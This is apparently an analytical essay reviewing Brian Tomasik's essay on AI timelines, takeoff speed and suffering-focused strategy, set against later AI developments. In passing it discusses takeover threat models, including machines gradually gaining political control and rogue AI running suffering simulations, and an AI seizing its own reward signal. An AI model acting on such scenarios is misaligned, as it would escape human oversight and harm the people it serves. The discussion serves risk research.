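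Yudkowsky's point about generality has proved more accurate than Tomasik's reply. A single language model can now write, program and answer questions in many fields. However, building one requires vast amounts of messy human text. Tomasik thought real-world problems, unlike Go, would need this kind of outside input. The insight also spread beyond one company.

Tomasik had larger doubts about planning and common sense. He thought the hard part of AGI was combining narrow abilities into an agent that can choose which to use when, and he didn't think anyone could bypass this by "scaling up deep reinforcement learning or something". Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding successful actions. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who expected at least half a dozen more major breakthroughs before AI arrived. Tomasik correctly expected deep learning to remain a big component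 of future systems, partly because the human cortex seems to rely on something like it.

One of his footnotes comes close to describing how developers later trained language models. He imagines a program that outputs one letter at a time and earns a reward when a human judge finds the result funny. It would produce garbage such as "klAfSFpqA" practically forever, because it would almost never earn a reward. He then suggests training a simple language model first, so that the output is mostly coherent, but objects that this turns a general problem into a narrow one. Developers later did much the same thing on an enormous scale. They trained models to predict text, which taught them far more than how to form sentences, and then applied reinforcement learning, often using another model's imitation of human judgment as the reward.

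Tomasik may therefore have been right that reinforcement learning *alone* wouldn't be enough. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2020) wrote that deep reinforcement learning had improved a little faster than expected over the previous five years, while unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data, had improved "way faster". But Tomasik was wrong to infer a long delay from the weakness of one method. He was also reassured that businesses seldom used reinforcement learning, which was one reason he thought Google was many decades away from a mammal-level AGI. Developers now routinely use it to train commercial models.

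*Thoughts on short timelines*, by another suffering-focused writer, also plays down AlphaGo. It argues that if AGI were less than ten years away, ground-breaking results should be appearing all the time, and they weren't. It allows for one exception, in which progress speeds up later, and the surprises of 2022 and 2023 look more like that.

### More like the economy than like a person

Tomasik expected AI over the next 30 years to resemble the Internet or factory automation. People would mostly improve routine processes, and the world would speed up through the combined abilities of all the software. For example, he pictured increasingly sophisticated bots editing Wikipedia. He thought humanlike artificial agents might exist in 100 years, and that there might never be a distinct AGI on a single supercomputer.

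Tomasik borrowed an analogy from Hanson, who expects superintelligence to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places, as industry did. Someone in the year 1000 who knew only that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might instead have imagined a blacksmith forging it.

In November 2015 Tomasik added a note saying he was leaning further this way. He now expected vastly more powerful software tools long before highly competent autonomous agents, because common-sense autonomous behavior was much harder to create. He concluded that AGI was very far off and that work on it might be somewhat less important than he had thought.

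Tomasik expected one kind of system to do narrow jobs and a different kind, much later, to act for itself. Tools did come first, but agents followed within about a decade, and developers built them largely out of the same language models that people were already using as tools. Alexander still counts weak agency among AI's limitations, but the software tasks that AI can complete have been getting longer at an exponential rate. If this continues, he thinks AI could reach human level near the early end of his range of dates.

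He was also unsure whether companies would have any incentive to build highly autonomous AI, since the payoff might be far away. He thought academia or government was better suited to the work, though he acknowledged that Google might lead. In his table, he gives a 62% chance that a government will build the first human-level AGI. Companies have clearly found the incentive, though his forecast could still come true if a state takes over a company's project.

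Besides the 10- to 50-fold surge in funding he described in his reply to Bostrom, Tomasik suggested that a military race might multiply funding for AGI research by as much as 100. According to Asterisk, AI received billions of dollars in venture capital between 2016 and 2022. This supports his expectation that funding would increase before human-level AI was developed, but it doesn't show by what multiple funding has grown.

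The comparison with the economy still has some merit, because even a very useful technology takes years to spread through ordinary jobs. Alexander estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. But AI has so far spread faster than personal computers did in nearly every way, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage.

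### Robots and public attention

Tomasik expected a wide variety of animal-like and even plant-like robots in the coming decades, well before human-level AI. They would gradually become more sophisticated, and by the time they approached the intelligence of birds and mammals, people would be discussing AI at the dinner table. He didn't expect robots to acquire skills in the order that evolution produced them. The computer Deep Blue, for example, played chess better than any animal but was less capable than a blade of grass in other respects.

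Driverless cars are among the clearest examples of robots at work in 2026. Alexander estimates that regulation has delayed Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, by only about five years. This is weak evidence about general-purpose robots, since a driverless car does only one job. It is still unclear whether robots will match a mammal's all-round competence before AI reaches human level, and shorter AI timelines leave less time for that.

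The dinner-table conversations began before the robots arrived. In February 2015, nine months after the first version, Tomasik added that publicity about AI risk had come far sooner than he imagined. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had appeared, and Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had joined the discussion.

Tomasik's table gives a 67% chance that AGI risk will be as mainstream a topic as global warming was in 2015 at least ten years before anyone builds human-level AGI. If AGI arrives in 2034, Alexander's median estimate, the topic had to be that mainstream by 2024. The forecast could therefore fail because AGI came early, even if Tomasik was right that society would take notice and too pessimistic about how soon.

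### Early arrival and gradual arrival

When AI reaches human level is a separate question from how quickly it improves after that. Reducing Suffering gives the example of Bostrom, who thought human-level AI might take up to a century but superhuman AI would probably follow shortly afterward. AI could also reach human level early and then take decades to go far beyond it. On the same page, Tomasik quotes a survey of experts who were asked to assume that human-level AI exists. Their median probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions was 10% within two years and 75% within 30.

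So far AI has advanced in the uneven way Tomasik predicted. Alexander calls its skills "spiky" and suggests that a system able to beat human experts might be massively superhuman in some ways and hopeless in others. Tomasik's doubt that AGI would arrive at a single moment is also easier to agree with now. Helen Toner, in *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, prefers "human-level AI" to "AGI" because the phrase is vaguer and leads people to ask "human-level at what?"

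OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the companies that Whitfill and Wu studied, were all developing advanced AI at the same time. This supports Tomasik's expectation that AI development would have many participants at the current pace. But Alexander thinks China is losing the AI race, and any lead would matter more if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

Alexander's forecasts suggest that the soft-takeoff view could prove wrong even if AI progress starts gradually. His median estimate for the time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields is four years. His median for the time until AI actually *does* half of all knowledge-work jobs is ten years, because companies have to adopt it and regulators may get in the way. In most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has finished spreading. Tomasik expected many sectors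 of society to adjust together as AI improved, but if Alexander is right, most of them will still be adjusting to human-level AI when superhuman AI arrives.

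## What the essay advised people focused on suffering to do

Tomasik expected society as a whole to decide how AI turns out, so he did not advise altruists to concentrate on a few developers. He thought institutions, values and cooperation would matter more, and that people without technical training could do much of the work. In the essay, which is on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, he called DeepMind and similar companies "ripples in a long-term wave" of machine progress. He thought they were worth influencing, but not vastly more so than other powerful people.

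This advice looks weaker now that a few companies build the most advanced AI, because a company's decisions can matter enormously even if it never takes over the world.

Tomasik also assumed there would be plenty of time. He suggested spending five to ten years deciding whether suffering reducers want human-controlled AI, another five to ten getting to know researchers and developers, and then ten to twenty lobbying for safety funding. The stages could overlap, but if done one after another, they would end between 2034 and 2054. That pace made sense given that he would have been surprised by AGI before 2064, but it is far too slow if AGI arrives in the 2030s.

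Tomasik advised against confronting AI developers or lobbying to restrict their research, at least in the short term. He considered them "the allies we need most", since most of them didn't want uncontrolled AI either. He was more worried about starting an arms race, and warned that talking too much about AGI with military leaders might do that.

### Losing control slowly

Tomasik thought many uncontrolled intelligence explosions would happen "softly though inexorably". Without needing to rebel, machines might first become valuable trading partners, then put people out of business by being more productive, and then gain enough political influence to run the world.

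Tomasik compared this to the world economy, which is more capable than any single person, constantly improves its own tools, and pushes toward greater output whether or not any particular person wants that. Scott Alexander objected to a similar claim about corporations, arguing that no number of ordinary eight-year-olds could form a team good enough to beat a chess grandmaster. Tomasik replied that corporations evolve, because well-organized ones last longer and others copy them.

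Even if Tomasik is right about this, today's companies still need human workers and customers, which gives people some power over them. An economy in which AIs did most of the work and buying would need neither. The comparison may therefore make a gradual loss of control look less dangerous than it would be.

### Planning for the less likely case

Tomasik credits Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014) with the argument that hard takeoffs may deserve more attention even if they are less likely, because society would have the least warning and the fewest people would be working on the problem.

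The argument depends on the probability of each scenario and on how much good extra work would do in it. Tomasik puts the probability of a soft takeoff at 70%. If the other 30% were all hard takeoffs, work on hard takeoffs would have to be more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as effective as work on soft ones to be the better choice. If the probabilities were 5% for a hard takeoff and 95% for a soft one, it would have to be more than 19 times as effective.

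Tomasik called the argument reasonable but thought hard takeoffs might be too improbable for it to succeed. He also thought early work could do a lot of good in a soft takeoff. Studying the most likely futures, he wrote, helps with other problems, such as international relations, while studying an unlikely one mostly doesn't. He thought finding out what will happen was more important than refining estimates of how much each outcome matters. He wrote that medieval philosophers would have learned more by asking whether God existed than by calculating which acts of devotion had the greatest potential payoff.

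The medieval example isn't really an answer to Cotton-Barratt and Ord, because people can study which futures are likely and still spend their money where it would do the most good. Tomasik partly concedes this later in the essay, where he says some investment in early, hard takeoffs could make sense even if they seem very unlikely.

A better reply is that slower scenarios have their own advantages. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes this point about when AI arrives, rather than how fast it takes off. Very short timelines may be more neglected, but longer ones give people time to gather resources and understand the problem better. A slow takeoff would have some of the same advantages.

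In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom raised a different doubt about preparing for a slow takeoff. He suggested that better solutions would appear along the way and make most early preparations obsolete. Tomasik answered that early ideas can last, as images from the *Terminator* films have in discussions of AI risk, and that some mathematical results never go out of date.

It is harder to decide whether to *change* the speed of takeoff. Tomasik thought a slow takeoff would give more groups time to compromise and would usually make human control more likely. A fast takeoff would make a singleton more likely, which might prevent disastrous conflicts between AIs. To choose between them, he needed to know whether human control would reduce suffering.

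### Would human control mean less suffering?

Tomasik thought a rogue AI would create enormous numbers of digital minds, some of which might suffer. The popular picture, in which the AI ends both suffering and happiness by killing everything on Earth, leaves these minds out. Humans in control of advanced AI might also create such minds. He compared the two futures using what he called "made-up estimates" in arbitrary units, with negative numbers for suffering and positive numbers for suffering prevented. The totals below are sums of his entries.

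| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme behavior | −10 | n/a |
| Preserving wild-animal suffering | n/a | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | n/a | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | n/a | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | n/a | −15 |
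| Expanding the multiverse | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | n/a | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Tomasik expected experiments to cause less suffering if humans controlled AI than if a rogue AI did, because humans have empathy. He compared this to current efforts to reduce pain in animal testing. But humans might also want far more conscious simulations than a typical rogue AI would. His examples were video games in which players kill conscious monsters, and a simulated party where spiders eat insects on the ceiling. He didn't think most of these simulations would involve intense suffering, but he thought there might be a huge number of them.

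The totals differ by 18.2 units, less than 9% of either total. Without the entries for sadists and environmentalists, they would be equal. Almost half of the rogue AI's total comes from the very speculative possibility that it could manipulate physics to make the multiverse larger or longer-lasting, which would make room for more suffering.

Some AIs might want the opposite. An AI whose goal was to eliminate cancer, for instance, would have a reason to shrink the multiverse, since a smaller one would contain less cancer. For such a "minimizer", Tomasik suggested changing the −100 to about +50, which brings the rogue AI's total to −60. This 150-unit change is more than eight times the original gap. He guessed that minimizers were less common than maximizers, but didn't know by how much. If one rogue AI in five were a minimizer, the average total would be −180.

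So the listed numbers slightly favor the rogue AI, and minimizers strengthen the case for it. Yet later in the essay, Tomasik says a "first-guess calculation" may favor human-inspired AI. He may have revised the list or the later passage without updating the other, but that is only a guess.

In his table at Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik also slightly favors human control, giving a 52% chance that human-controlled AGI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI. The categories differ a little, since an AI modeled on human minds could still escape human control. But in the same table he gives a 72% chance that human-inspired space colonization, if it happens, will cause more suffering than it prevents.

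Critics can fairly call the estimates arbitrary, because nobody knows how to compare a suffering subroutine with a simulated war. Tomasik said the analysis had "huge error bars" and might leave out whatever matters most. The list helps readers see which assumptions determine the answer, but a difference of 18 invented units doesn't justify choosing a side.

### Near misses

Work on AI safety could also make things worse if it only partly succeeded. Tomasik imagines designers who want an AI to create vast numbers of happy simulated people. To save computing power, the AI leaves out some detail, and the simulated people develop mental disorders or go mad in their alien surroundings.

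An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in this debate, would almost never make this mistake, because that goal has nothing to do with people. If humans were still in control, they would probably notice the problem and fix it. The danger may therefore be greatest when designers can give an AI goals close to human values but cannot correct it afterward.

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, calls these outcomes "near misses". Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe a particularly simple one. An AI has a complete description of human values, V, and is meant to maximize it, but one wrong sign would make it maximize −V and pursue whatever humans consider worst. They discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to avoid this by never giving the AI a full description of human values, so that reversing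 its goal would not point it toward anything worse than death.

A mistake of this kind has already happened on a small scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes an OpenAI language model that was supposed to minimize text that people rated poorly but maximized it because of a bug. Such errors can therefore occur in real training, but this case doesn't show that one would persist in a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

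Suffering reducers disagree about the value of ordinary safety research. Sotala and Gloor recommend general work on aligning AI with human values, since most people don't want astronomical suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide says alignment could prevent some s-risks but is unlikely to be "robustly positive", partly because of near misses and the risk that cruel people could use an obedient AI.

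### Designs that fail safe

Tomasik advised people focused on suffering to look for AI designs that "fail safe", meaning that the AI would not spread massive suffering through space even if humans lost control of it. He suggested AIs that don't colonize space, minimizers instead of maximizers, and AIs with simple goals that require fewer complex subroutines.

It is hard to tell which AI goals would be safest. An AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible would have few resources left for anything else. An AI trying to make just one paperclip on each planet could do so with few resources, then use the rest on research and simulations to make sure it had succeeded. The first might therefore cause less suffering, but it might also try to create new universes to fill with paperclips, and the second would be easier to compromise with.

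Gloor applied the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A system whose only goal is its reward signal might seize control of that signal. It would then need very few resources to meet its goal and could use the rest for defense and research. Gloor therefore thought safety work on such systems might be especially valuable. This has become more relevant now that developers use reinforcement learning in commercial AI, although Gloor was thinking of systems with reinforcement learning as their top-level control structure.

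Gloor also proposes a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, which would take over if the main goal failed certain safety checks. Designers would have to agree on the checks, make sure the backup started at the right time, and choose the backup goal carefully. Sotala and Gloor warn that if the backup goal were reducing suffering, rival AIs might blackmail the system by creating suffering or threatening to.

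Tomasik thought the "fail-safe" in his first suggestion might be no easier to build than a fully controlled AI, because anyone able to stop an AI from colonizing space could probably control it altogether. He also expected people with other values to object. He guessed that most AI scientists would want an AI that had killed humanity to at least spread life and complexity into space.

Gloor, by contrast, considered fail-safe measures positive or "at worst 'unobjectionable'" for virtually all other value systems. This is plausible for a backup goal that takes over only after something has gone wrong, but much less so for a ban on colonizing space, because many people hope their descendants, biological or digital, will live there.

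### What Tomasik thought was worth doing

Tomasik roughly guessed the value of eight kinds of work to people focused on reducing suffering, scoring each out of 10. He gave a 10 to finding out whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering, and listed no drawbacks. He thought the answer was far from obvious, and that the leading figures in AI safety hadn't looked for it because suffering wasn't their main concern.

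Tomasik also gave 10 to suffering-focused safety, including fail-safe designs, but only 4 to ordinary work on controlling AI and giving it the right values. He thought controlled AI was more likely good than bad but wasn't sure, and he expected many others to work on the problem because everyone had a reason to care about it.

Tomasik rated studying the economics and politics of takeoff, and trying to improve them, at 3. This is surprisingly low, given that he expected society as a whole to shape AI. He reasoned that more people already study economic and social trends than technical safety, and that technological progress is hard to redirect.

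Three projects got 2:

- *Promoting cooperation on AI's values.* The best-known version is "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Tomasik's table gives a 0.5% chance that humanity's AGI will use a design very close to it.
- *Making whole-brain emulation safer.* Tomasik was more confident that this would reduce suffering, because emulated humans would probably colonize space whether or not the transition went well. But he gave emulation only a 30% chance of arriving before other forms of AGI.
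- *Influencing the morals of whoever will control AI.* He worried that this was uncooperative, since each group would push for its own values.

Tomasik gave promoting a singleton a score of 1. A singleton might prevent conflicts between AIs, but helping the leading project could also intensify an arms race, and he thought it was far too early to know who would lead.

Overall, Tomasik advised working mainly on questions specific to suffering and supporting AI safety with money and other resources when good opportunities arose. He believed several times as many brilliant altruists were working on AI safety as on reducing suffering in the far future, so an extra person might achieve more by working on suffering.

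One of Tomasik's two top priorities was to work out whether AI safety *as a whole* was good for suffering reducers. Within about two years, his own institute had become less interested in this question. Gloor wrote in 2016 that the institute had initially focused too much on it, and that it "may be less important" than it had seemed. AI safety covers many kinds of work, so people can pick the projects that help and avoid the risky ones. This is a good reason to stop waiting for a general answer, although anyone choosing among projects still needs to know which failures would be worst.

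### Influence and resemblance

Gloor's paper has the clearest connection to Tomasik. Gloor thanks him in the acknowledgements for "the central idea" and for feedback on earlier versions, and the paper links to the essay's comparison of rogue and human-inspired AI. Tomasik had helped start the institute where Gloor worked, so the idea may have spread through conversation as much as through the essay.

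The link to Sotala and Gloor is less direct. They reprint part of Gloor's paper and cite two other works by Tomasik, one on wild animals and one on suffering subroutines, but not this essay.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide cites the essay as an example of early research on s-risks and for the claim that an uncontrolled AI might run many computations that involve suffering. But the center's priorities have moved somewhat away from those in the essay. The guide describes technical work on preventing conflict between AIs as a focus of the center, while Tomasik gave his lowest score to promoting a singleton, the only project on his list aimed mainly at preventing such conflict.

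Not all of the institute's other writers adopted the soft-takeoff view. In another essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, Gloor argues that if human-level AI takes a long time to arrive, the transition is more likely to be abrupt, because hardware would by then be powerful enough to run many copies of a single brain emulation at high speed.

Other writers have reached similar conclusions, though there is no clear sign that they got them from Tomasik. Magnus Vinding also gives priority to suffering and doubts that AI will suddenly outgrow the rest of the economy, but he and Tomasik both draw on older arguments by Hanson and others. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* suggests giving AIs certain good values even if they don't obey us, which resembles the fail-safe idea.

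By 2026, some writers were proposing "suffering-focused AI governance", which would judge laws and institutions partly by how well they prevent suffering. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning AI with society's present values could lock in present moral failings. Tomasik had the same worry about humans who keep control of AI but ignore suffering subroutines. However, anyone who took suffering seriously could have reached this conclusion independently.

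Tomasik says he added material on hard and soft takeoff to Wikipedia's "Intelligence explosion" article, instead of discussing them further in the essay, because more people would read it there. The influence of this material is hard to measure, since other editors can rewrite it and few readers check who wrote it.
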